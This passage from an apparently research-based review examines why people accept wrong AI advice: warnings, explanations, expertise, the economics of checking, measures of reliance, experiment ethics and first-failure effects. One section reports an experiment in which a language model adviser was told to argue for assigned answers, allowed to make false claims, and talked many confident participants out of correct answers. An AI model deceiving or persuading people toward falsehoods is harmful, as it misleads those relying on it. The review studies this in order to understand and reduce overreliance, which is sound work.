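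The paper's pooled analysis suggests the opposite, implying that people followed about 80% of wrong answers under time pressure. The results may differ because the pooled analysis treats unanswered questions differently. It is clearer that time pressure made people worse at the puzzles in general. In the pooled results, it lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without the chatbot and when the chatbot was right, and by 11.3 points when the chatbot was wrong.

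The pathology experiment described earlier also found as many harmful switches with a countdown as without one. In Beck's experiment, time spent barely correlated with accuracy on its own, though slower participants did somewhat better once the statistical model adjusted for other differences. More time is likely to help people who use it to check the AI's answers, but none of these experiments shows that people generally do.

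### Warnings and training

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a simple remedy, telling people that the AI makes mistakes. In the first experiment, 175 university students classified images of fictional tissue samples by whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Before starting, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

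Students told nothing about the AI's accuracy accepted more of its errors as the task went on. In the second half of the AI-assisted task, they made significantly more errors on the ten samples than students who had read that 20% of recommendations were wrong. The two groups given a figure did not differ reliably from each other, so the data do not establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The experiment does support telling people something about the error rate.

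The warning did not work by correcting a belief that the AI was never wrong. Students given no information guessed afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time. The true rate was 16.7%, and both informed groups' guesses were further off. The students in Skitka's study had likewise followed a monitoring aid while underestimating its accuracy.

A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced errors in a second experiment. In the third, people who worked without the biased AI made fewer errors than people who had it, including those who were warned.

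Longer instruction doesn't reliably prevent this either. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed recommendations even though they had taken a course on language models. The teaching page *The harsh verdict gets a pass* includes a preprint by Puppart and Aru, *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance*, in its reading list as a reason why advice to be more sceptical underperforms.

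A warning can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute describe experiments from 2020 and 2023 in which Kim and Song found that people became less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after receiving a figure for its accuracy, whether the figure was for successes or errors.

### Explanations

By 2024, the evidence was already mixed on whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Many researchers had expected them to solve the problem, because a user who sees an AI's reasoning can find the flaw in it. Some of the studies that Vicente and Matute review found that explanations reduced overreliance, and others found that they increased it. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

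Newer experiments also don't show that explanations help people reject wrong AI advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations as without. Shaw and Nave's chatbot justified each of its wrong answers, and people who consulted it followed most of those answers. The experiment had no comparison group without justifications, so it doesn't show whether the justifications helped or hurt.

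An explanation helps only if the reader can test it. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds, but a made-up account of a football shirt's colour contains nothing to check. Beck's participants had a table instead of an explanation, and caught most of the errors they could find by looking. Showing people the evidence for an answer may therefore be more useful than showing them the AI's reasons for it, but an experiment would have to compare the two directly.

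### Deciding before seeing the advice

People may accept fewer errors if they are asked to answer before they see the AI's advice. The film experiments tested a weaker version of this remedy, in which people had to ask for the AI's answer and so had a chance to think first. This made little difference. With no money at stake, people got 11% of questions right when they had to ask and 7% when the answer appeared automatically. With money at stake, the figures were 16% and 14%. These small differences may be due to differences between the participants, because the comparison is between separate experiments.

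Answering before seeing the assistant's recommendation can also reduce accuracy. In the invented rental-contract experiment, the 200 participants who answer first end up with the assistant's answer 42% of the time when it is wrong and 90% of the time when it is right. Suppose these rates are 52% and 95% for the extra 100 participants, who see each recommendation immediately. Answering first then prevents an average of 0.5 mistakes per person on the five planted errors (5 × 10%) but causes 0.75 on the other 15 questions (15 × 5%). It reduces overreliance but makes people slightly less accurate overall, and the net loss would be larger if the assistant made fewer errors.

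### Expertise

In the mammogram experiment and several others, people who knew the subject accepted fewer errors. In the tutoring experiment, a wrong verdict also reduced trained tutors' right answers by a smaller share than other participants'. Beck's results suggest why knowledge helps. Anyone could spot a misread digit, but most people missed the errors that depended on the reporting rules.

Shaw and Nave similarly found that, among participants who opened the chat, those who scored higher on a short reasoning test or reported that they enjoy thinking hard were less likely to follow wrong answers. Some of this difference probably reflects skill at the puzzles, since a person who has solved a puzzle can see that the chatbot is wrong.

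Knowing about AI seems to matter less than knowing the subject. A background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the aircraft experiment, and the Greek teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the most likely to leave a harsh AI score unchanged. But the pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment, most of whom had over 15 years of experience, still changed some right answers to wrong ones.

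### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the variation in these rates comes from what researchers count, as it did with the rental experiment's scores. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the 79.8% rate drops to 42% when the denominator is all questions on which the chatbot would have been wrong, and to about 21% when it is all questions.

Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining variation. People reject errors more easily when they can check them quickly or already know the answer. The table lists the main results from lowest to highest, but the order doesn't rank how gullible people are, because the last two columns differ from row to row.

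| Study | Task | How often the AI was wrong | Comparison | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating tumour cells | About half of the images | Own answers two weeks earlier | Changes from right to wrong, among all answers with AI | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identifying aircraft | Half of the recommendations | Own first answers | Switches to wrong advice, among all easy trials with AI advice | 9.0% (public), 3.9% (cadets) |
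| Kahn and colleagues | Identifying aircraft | Half of the recommendations | Own first answers | Switches to wrong advice, among easy trials with wrong advice | 18.2% (public), 8.3% (cadets) |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnosing written cases | 3 of 6 cases | Doctors with correct advice | Drop in average score over all cases | 14 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Recalling film details | Nearly always | People without AI | Drop in accuracy, no money at stake | 18 points |
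| Beck and colleagues | Checking emissions figures | 4 of the 7 scored figures | None without AI | Wrong figures accepted | 18% to 69%, by type of error |
| Chen and colleagues | Judging a tutor's praise | 4 of 20 examples | Same people without AI | Right answers lost (estimate) | 30% (tutors), 47% (others) |
| Skitka | Simulated flight | 12 of 100 events | None for this figure | Wrong directives followed | 65% |
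| Dratsch and colleagues | Grading mammograms | 12 of 50 images | Same readers with right suggestions | Wrong grades when the suggestion was wrong | 55% to 80%, by experience |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Reasoning puzzles | About half of the questions | People without the chatbot | Wrong answers followed after opening the chat | 79.8% |

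## Deciding whether an accepted error shows a bias

People who follow an aid that is nearly always right will accept most of its rare errors, and following it may still be sensible. A high acceptance rate alone therefore does not show that they are biased. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of an answer, following the AI is the better choice. But if they follow it the one time in 100,000 that it is wrong, an experimenter who judges reliance by its outcome will record overreliance.

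Fok and Weld prefer to judge reliance by the person's strategy rather than the outcome. By their definition, relying on the AI is appropriate whenever the person can expect it to do better than she would. In their example, an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will repay, but one of them defaults. Judging by outcome would make the loan officer right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although she had the same information both times.

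In an experiment with planted errors, unlike in the loan example, the participant can find evidence that the aid is wrong. But looking for it takes effort, and she has to decide whether to look before she knows whether there is an error.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made a related argument in 2000 about people who monitor machines. They wrote that to call these people complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. An operator can't look at several instruments at once, so even the best pattern of checking will miss some faults. Moray and Inagaki concluded that researchers can call an operator complacent only after working out how often he ought to check and showing that he checked less often.

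*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty. By this standard, people in an earlier experiment who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had grown complacent. Different penalties in the model could reverse the verdict.

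### When checking pays

A person should check an answer if the loss she can expect to avoid is greater than the cost of checking. Let *e* be the probability that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss from accepting an error and *k* the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With one, it is *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L* for the errors that slip through, plus *k*. Checking is the cheaper choice when

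*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

so the break-even error rate is *k* ÷ (*d* × *L*).

Suppose that in the invented rental-contract experiment, looking up a clause takes $1 worth of a participant's time and catches 60% of errors, and each accepted error costs her $20. The break-even error rate is then 1 ÷ (0.6 × 20), or about 8.3%. The table shows what she gains or loses by checking all 20 answers at different error rates.

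| Assistant's error rate | Cost of checking | Expected loss avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the experiment | $20 | $60 | $40 gain |
| 8.3%, the break-even rate | $20 | $20 | zero |
| 2%, an assumed rate in ordinary use | $20 | $4.80 | $15.20 loss |

Never checking is a costly mistake in the experiment, but it is sensible in ordinary use unless an error costs more than about $83. People who skip the checks in the experiment would therefore not necessarily be wrong to skip them in ordinary use.

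Participants also don't know that the error rate is 25%. Someone who is used to 2% and expects the same here has no reason to check until she comes across some mistakes. The experimenter can deal with this by telling participants the error rate or by asking them to estimate it, as Skitka did.

Accepting an error also doesn't show that a person failed to check. If a check catches 60% of errors, someone who checks every answer and relies on the result will still accept 40% of them. The acceptance rate in the rental experiment is 42%, about what we would expect if everyone had checked every answer. The experimenter needs a record of who opened the contract and found the clause to know whether they did. She can estimate *d*, the share of errors a check catches, by asking a separate group to check every answer.

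### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that checking does no harm, but people who check sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. If they do this to 5% of right answers and each mistake costs $20, the break-even error rate in the rental example rises from 8.3% to 15.4%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI designed to be right 75% of the time. They overrode right advice more often than wrong advice, in 20.8% of all trials compared with 9.7%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI, but their actual accuracy was between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on which version of the advice they saw.

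People can also check selectively. Fok and Weld point out that experienced photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure in most conditions but override it in snow, where they know it fails. So *e* in the rule should be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, given everything the person can see. A participant who skips the checks on answers that look routine may be acting reasonably even if the average error rate is high.

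A person who checks an aid early on also learns how far to trust it later. The rule leaves out this benefit, so someone who follows it will check an unfamiliar aid too little.

### Following too often, or at the wrong times

People can follow an aid about as often as they should and still follow it on the wrong occasions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, separates the two problems by comparing people's scores with those of an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The method uses four scores:

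- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but can choose the best occasions.
- The actual score is what the participants achieved.

The losses are then

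reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the rental experiment, always following the assistant gives 3,000 right answers out of 4,000, and the participants got 3,190. Their first answers differed from the assistant's 1,630 times. An ideal decision-maker who always knew which answer was right would have switched in the 750 of these cases where the assistant was right, and would have scored 3,700. Because the participants also switched 750 times, the constrained benchmark is 3,700 too, and the reliance loss is zero. However, 300 of their switches were to wrong answers, and the discrimination loss is (3,700 − 3,190) ÷ (3,700 − 3,000), or 73%.

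An experimenter who looked only at the 42% acceptance rate might have told participants to trust the assistant less, when they actually needed help identifying which recommendations were wrong.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this hurt their performance only a little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

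The method can also show that an experiment was a poor test of collaboration. In Lai and Tan's (2019) experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that they would have done better by always following it in every condition Guo and colleagues examined. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own judgements.

Benchmarks like these are partly guesswork, because when every case is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. Guo and colleagues' main results, like the rental calculation, use an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows the answers, which sets an upper limit that no real person could reach. They checked their conclusions against a more modest benchmark that groups similar cases.

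The ideal decision-maker also takes in all the information without effort. A participant who sensibly skips a laborious check can therefore show a discrimination loss, so the method can't determine whether she should have checked. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or make the effort to verify it. It counts unverified use separately from departures from the ideal choice. Experimenters can do the same if they record checking as well as answers.

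### How well the objection holds up

A paid experiment supports part of the objection. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people classify statements as true or false using probabilities from an AI. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. They gave the AI's judgement about the right weight but gave their own too much. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this made their own judgements only slightly less precise. So people can put in less effort because of an AI and still follow it too rarely.

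People also respond to how much effort checking takes, as the objection predicts. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier work in which people relied on an AI more when its output was harder to check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which people engaged more when verification took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. But people may still check too little. In the rental experiment, a check is worth $3 on average, so participants who know the error rate should keep checking until a check costs $3. If most stop at 50 cents, they are checking too little even by the objection's standard.

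The objection is weakest where checking takes only a glance. In Skitka's study, students without an aid noticed nearly all the events that the aid failed to announce, so the aided students could presumably have noticed them with little effort. But the aided students did better over the whole session, so they may have been using their attention well.

It also matters who bears the loss. A doctor who checks a diagnosis spends her own time, while most of the harm from an error falls on the patient. Similarly, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that a shallow code review becomes the rational choice if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Such behaviour may be reasonable for the individual and still be a serious problem for the hospital or company. Making checks easier, or giving reviewers a larger stake in the result, would then work better than urging them to be careful.

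To claim automation bias, an experimenter should show that people skipped a check that was worth making, given what they knew. She can report overreliance without showing this.

### Other explanations

Participants who suspect that the experimenter has planted errors will look for them. They will accept fewer errors than they would in ordinary use, and probably fewer right answers too. If both rates fall suddenly after a participant catches an obvious error, the participant may have become suspicious or may have sensibly lost confidence in the aid. The experimenter should therefore ask participants at the end, before revealing the study's purpose, what they thought it was about, because asking directly about planted errors would suggest the idea to them. She can then check whether those who guessed accepted fewer errors than the rest.

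Some participants try to do what they think the experimenter wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. They may follow the aid because they assume she supplied it for them to use, or object to its answers to look careful. To measure this, she can tell a random half of the participants that she is studying how assistants help people, and the other half that she is studying how people catch mistakes. Both halves should get the same information about the error rate. If the acceptance rate differs widely between them, much of it reflects what people think she wants.

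Low stakes make accepting errors more reasonable. Participants in the used-car experiment received a flat £2.50, so a wrong answer did not reduce their pay. With *L* at zero, checking is never worthwhile under the break-even rule. In some of the experiments described earlier, a bonus for right answers reduced the harm from wrong advice. Randomly assigning some participants to receive such a bonus would show whether it also helps in a new task. If they open the contract more often and accept fewer errors than the others, the others' acceptance rate partly reflects the lack of a reward. However, a bonus cannot reproduce the stakes for a radiologist who might miss a cancer.

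Some participants pay no attention to the task. If 20 of the 200 people in the rental experiment accept every recommendation without reading it, they account for 100 of the 420 accepted errors, and the others accept 36% of the planted errors they see. Inattentive participants tend to answer implausibly fast and to miss simple instructions unrelated to the aid. The experimenter should decide in advance which of these signs will be grounds for exclusion, but should not exclude people for accepting an obvious planted error, because that is the behaviour the experiment is meant to measure.

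The used-car experiment excluded 12 people who twice failed a test of whether they understood the task, and made everyone look at each car for at least 20 seconds. The compulsory wait prevents rapid clicking, but it also means that people lose no time by checking the evidence while they wait.

If the answer key is wrong, good judgement can look like bias. Suppose one of the assistant's five planted errors is actually right, and 160 of the 200 participants accept it. The rate for the four real errors is then 260 out of 800, or 32.5%. The usual sign of a faulty key is an item that the participants who do best on the other items are the most likely to get "wrong". The used-car experiment lowered this risk by having three experts judge the prices independently, without seeing the AI's advice.

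Unrepresentative participants are harder to detect, because one group's results don't show how another group would behave. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online crowd workers, 45% used tasks that did not match the participants' expertise, and about a third simulated the AI. Crowd workers may accept more errors than professionals because they know less and have less to lose. Or they may accept fewer, because people who take part in many studies learn to expect tricks. The experimenter can only find out by running the same items with the people whose behaviour she wants to predict.

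### Deception, consent and debriefing

Telling participants which answers are wrong would ruin the experiment, so they have to agree to take part without knowing everything. But withholding information is less serious than lying. The experimenter can truthfully say that the assistant makes mistakes and that she will explain the full purpose afterwards. If she uses a real system's errors, as in the rental experiment, she can also truthfully say that the answers came from an AI. Telling participants that invented answers came from a highly accurate product is a lie, and it also gives them a good reason to accept the errors.

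Ethics committees generally allow deception only if the study is valuable enough to justify it and a design without deception would not work. They also expect the experimenter to explain the deception as soon as reasonably possible. Participants should still learn beforehand about any risk that might affect their decision to take part, and they should be able to withdraw their data after learning of the deception. Employees' consent means little if they fear the consequences of refusing. Their managers should not see individual scores, which are also too imprecise to show who was careless.

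The most direct harm is that people may leave believing something false. Participants in the rental experiment accepted 420 errors, about two per person. A participant who now thinks that long-standing tenants need to give only two months' notice could act on that belief when she moves out. Telling her that "some answers were incorrect" would not help, because she wouldn't know which ones.

The debriefing should list every planted error beside the right answer and show the clause that proves it. People can keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false, so the experimenter should explain why the assistant's answer was wrong and then ask the question again. She should send the corrections to anyone who left early, since they saw some of the errors too. She should also point out which of the assistant's answers were right, or participants may leave distrusting everything it told them.

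Debriefing is harder when participants will return for another session, because telling them about the planted errors teaches them to expect more. But if the experimenter waits until the final session, participants may hold false beliefs for months. She can limit the harm by writing items about a fictional country's law or an imaginary drug, so that nobody can act on a mistake, or by correcting each session's errors immediately and accepting that later scores will be harder to interpret. Errors that could endanger someone's health or money should be corrected before participants leave each session.

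## How acceptance changes during a session

Participants in the invented rental-contract experiment accept 42% of the planted errors. That average could come from people who grow warier during the session, people who grow more trusting, or people who don't change. The table shows three invented patterns, with the errors listed in the order each person sees them.

| Planted error | Growing warier | No change | Growing more trusting |
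|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 42% | 30% |
| Second | 48% | 42% | 34% |
| Third | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Fourth | 34% | 42% | 48% |
| Fifth | 30% | 42% | 58% |
| Average | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The average acceptance rate alone doesn't show how often people would accept the first mistake of an assistant that has always been right. They would accept it 58% of the time in one pattern and 30% in another. Such trends do occur. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, for instance, students who weren't told how accurate the AI was accepted more of its errors as the task went on.

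### Plotting and modelling the trend

The simplest check is to graph the acceptance rate over the session, with one line for planted errors and another for correct answers. If both lines fall by the same amount, people are rejecting more of everything. They are getting better at spotting errors only if the line for errors falls further.

The experimenter can plot acceptance against the trial number or against the number of errors a person has already met. The trial number tracks practice, boredom and fatigue, while the error count tracks what people have learned about the aid. The two rise together, but the random order in the rental experiment lets the experimenter separate their effects. The first error comes at about question 7 on average, but can come anywhere from question 5 to question 16. If everyone met the errors at the same five points, the experimenter couldn't distinguish learning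 from fatigue.

The mixed model from the scoring section needs two more terms:

log-odds of accepting = overall level + effect of trial number + effect of errors already met + this person's tendency + this item's pull

A count of the errors a participant has already met should include every error the experimenter has shown them, whether or not they caught it. Careful people catch many errors and accept few, so a count of errors caught would predict lower acceptance even if nobody learned anything. A graph of acceptance before and after each person's first rejection is also misleading. People accepted every error before the first one they rejected, so the line must drop at that point even if they were answering at random.

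A slight decline in average acceptance may mean that everyone becomes a little warier, or that a few people stop trusting the aid while the rest don't change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found that an average hid a similar mixture in people's estimates of an AI's accuracy. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions with an AI's help. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. On average, the estimates moved about half as far as the evidence justified (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match the researchers' benchmark). But 67.3% of the time the estimate did not move, and when it did, the slope was 0.949.

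Biswas and colleagues therefore used one model for whether an estimate changed and another for how much. They caution that an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that a person learned nothing, since people may round their answers or not bother to report a small change. The higher slope also excludes everyone who didn't change their estimate, so it doesn't measure how well people learn in general.

### The first failure

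People tend to handle an aid's first error worse than later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. Accepting a first error is weak evidence of bias, because the person has had no warning, but it resembles what happens in practice when a good aid fails.

In their classic monitoring study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught either stayed constant, at a low or high level, or alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

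After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. A 15-minute experiment would probably have missed this. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. People with other tasks may have been moving their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, which, as Moray and Inagaki argued, is not necessarily a mistake.

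The routine missed malfunctions repeatedly, so this experiment doesn't isolate the first failure. An experimenter can isolate it by planting only one failure. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people who were flying a simulated aircraft by hand and monitoring several displays would detect a single failure over three sessions. In such a design, no earlier error can affect the result, but each person gives only one yes-or-no answer.

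Other researchers let people see failures during training and then tested whether this made them more careful. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes their group's task. Participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and when something breaks, an aid raises an alarm and diagnoses the fault. Participants can test most diagnoses by clicking on two to four readings, and the clicks show the experimenters what each person checked.

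In an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants who had never seen the aid fail did less to verify its diagnoses. People who had looked at all the necessary readings seldom followed a wrong diagnosis, so most of the errors came from not checking. But Manzey and colleagues also found signs that some people looked at contradictory readings without taking them in, or noticed them but discounted them, which can't be detected from a record of clicks.

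What people learn from a failure may apply only to failures of the same kind. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which 24 people used a similar simulation. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the rest were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the missing alarms later made fewer omission errors, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and made as many commission errors. Three quarters of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, experimenters who plant both missing alerts and wrong answers should count separately how many of each a person has encountered.

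Failures also seem to change people's behaviour more than successes do. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. The failures had stronger effects than the periods of reliable performance. Manzey and colleagues (the same three researchers) report the same pattern, but the two reports may use the same data.

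According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

### Five conversations with an adviser

The monitoring studies used alarms and gauges. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from the errors of an AI assistant that can argue back.

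Their participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5, or GPT-5 in the fourth experiment). The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

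In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or never right. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, whatever its record. The table shows how many people then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment | Average confidence in the original answer | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser always right until then | Right half the time | Never right |
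|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, conversations only | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth, AI adviser | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, human adviser | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the most useful for measuring overreliance. The researchers chose a fifth question that each participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser was always wrong and the switch rates include only harmful switches. In the other experiments, the adviser was right in about half of the final conversations, so many switches were improvements.

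The third experiment is also a good test of the first-failure effect. The fifth conversation contained the adviser's first error for people whose adviser had always been right, and its fifth error for people whose adviser had always been wrong. Both errors came at the same point in the session and concerned questions chosen in the same way. Among people who were told about the adviser's errors, 67% accepted the first error and 21% accepted the fifth, so a history of errors made them warier. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 50 people in each group.

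When the adviser was always wrong, feedback cut the damage from 48% to 21%. But it also left people more exposed to the first failure of an adviser with a perfect record. Although trusting an adviser after four confirmed successes is reasonable, 67% of people who had seen the successes confirmed gave up a right answer when the adviser failed, compared with 38% of people who had not.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high, and that people lose it rather than gain it. The loss is clear in the first experiment, where an adviser that was never right persuaded 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The evidence against a gain is weaker. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation and, if it had been right until then, 90% in the fifth. This was not a reliable increase, but the AI usually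 argued for the truth in the first conversation and did so only half the time in the fifth. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false positions, the increase was from 74% to 90%, which was statistically significant but became uncertain when they used a different baseline. A confirmed record of success probably does raise reliance, but reliance starts so high that it can't rise far.

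### Why people didn't learn without feedback

Participants in these experiments were unlikely to catch the adviser's errors by themselves. In the first two experiments, their original answers were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Across all four experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. It may be sensible for such people to defer to a well-argued answer.

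The design also removed a clue that people usually have, which is how often an adviser agrees with them. Someone who knows a subject would usually find that a bad adviser contradicts them far more often than a good one. But each participant had answered two of the first four questions confidently and correctly, and the other two confidently and incorrectly, so an adviser who was always right and one who was always wrong would each agree with them on two and disagree on two. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may have prevented learning, which could explain why some earlier experiments with human advisers found that people could recognise poor advice without feedback. Their result is therefore strongest for questions on which people can't judge the advice.

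In the third experiment's first four conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it didn't. In the second experiment, people rated the adviser that was never right as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often in the fifth conversation. Participants seem to have resisted particular claims without becoming more suspicious of the adviser. In Beck and colleagues' study, where nobody pointed out the early errors to participants either, those errors made no meaningful difference to later answers.

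Even people who knew the adviser was bad sometimes followed it. In the first experiment, participants who had feedback rated the adviser that was never right an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% of them still switched to its answer on the final question. They had almost no confidence in their own answers to that question, though. The researchers calculated that about 40% of people that unsure would have switched by chance.

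### Conversations, hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, some participants got a hint, a single message stating which answer was correct, instead of a conversation. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched their answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Experiments that show a one-line recommendation may therefore underestimate how often people accept a chatbot's errors when it can defend its answers. Without feedback, people switched about as often after hints from good sources (19%) as after hints from bad ones (16%), and conversations showed the same pattern. With feedback, the figures for hints were 25% and 6%, so people can learn how far to trust a source without talking with it.

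The fourth experiment recruited adults online and gave some of them another participant as an adviser. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A good record also helped the AI far more than it helped the humans. These differences may reflect the human advisers' weaker arguments rather than a preference for machines. The human advisers often knew little about the positions they had to argue for, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they argued for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. Participants who heard a bad argument for a right answer had a reason not to give the adviser much credit for it.

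### Two false trends

A graph of acceptance by trial number can mislead when the items come in a fixed order, as two of these experiments show. In the first experiment, the adviser who was never right persuaded 35% of people in the fourth conversation and 61% in the fifth. Acceptance rose because the researchers had chosen questions that participants felt sure about for the first four conversations and one that they felt unsure about for the fifth, not because people had forgiven the adviser. The third experiment ended with an especially confident answer, and without feedback, acceptance of the good adviser's answers fell from 100% to 38%. Randomizing the item order for each participant prevents this problem.

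The adviser's behaviour also changed. The language model was supposed to defend its position, but it gave up in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. When it disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 71% of the time if it held firm and only 8% if it gave up. A fall in acceptance could therefore occur because the adviser became less consistent, not because people grew more sceptical. Experimenters who use a live chatbot should read or automatically screen its replies for planted errors that it has withdrawn. Fixed recommendations, as in the rental experiment, avoid this problem.

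### Feedback and the first planted error

Withholding feedback until the end suits most attempts to predict ordinary use, but some users get feedback constantly, such as programmers whose code fails within seconds. Much real feedback falls somewhere between none and constant, and Jones and colleagues note that they tested only full, authoritative feedback or none. An experimenter could test whether occasional corrections are enough by, for example, revealing the right answer to a random third of the questions.

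An experimenter can measure both how often people accept the first planted error and how feedback affects their acceptance of later ones in the same session. Everyone works without feedback until they have answered the first question with a planted error. From then on, a random half of the participants are told the right answer after each question. The feedback can't affect anyone's response to the first error, and the difference in acceptance between the two halves on later errors shows how much effect the feedback has.

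Where to put the first error is harder, because a late error comes after more right answers but also after more work. Three groups can separate these effects:

| Group | When the assistant is available | First error | Right answers seen before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early error | From question 1 | Question 5 | 4 |
| Late error | From question 1 | Question 15 | 14 |
| Late start | From question 11 | Question 15 | 4 |

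The late-error and late-start groups see the error at the same point in the session, so a difference between them comes from the late-error group's longer run of right answers. A difference between the early-error and late-start groups comes from time spent on the task. Each planted error should come first equally often in every group, or differences between the errors may explain differences between the groups.

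The acceptance rate on the first planted error is usually the best baseline if a researcher can keep only one number from a session. Participants have met no earlier planted error that could have taught them to be careful, and the total number planted can't have affected them yet. Later responses combine people's initial tendency to follow the aid with what they have learned from it, and people who catch different errors learn different things.

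Counting only the first error leaves most of the data unused. With 200 participants and a rate of 58%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, before allowing for differences between the planted errors. The experimenter should also report the average over all five errors, as a separate result. Even the first error comes earlier than it typically would in ordinary use. Rental participants have seen about six right answers before it, whereas someone using an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time would see 49 on average.

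### From an hour to several months

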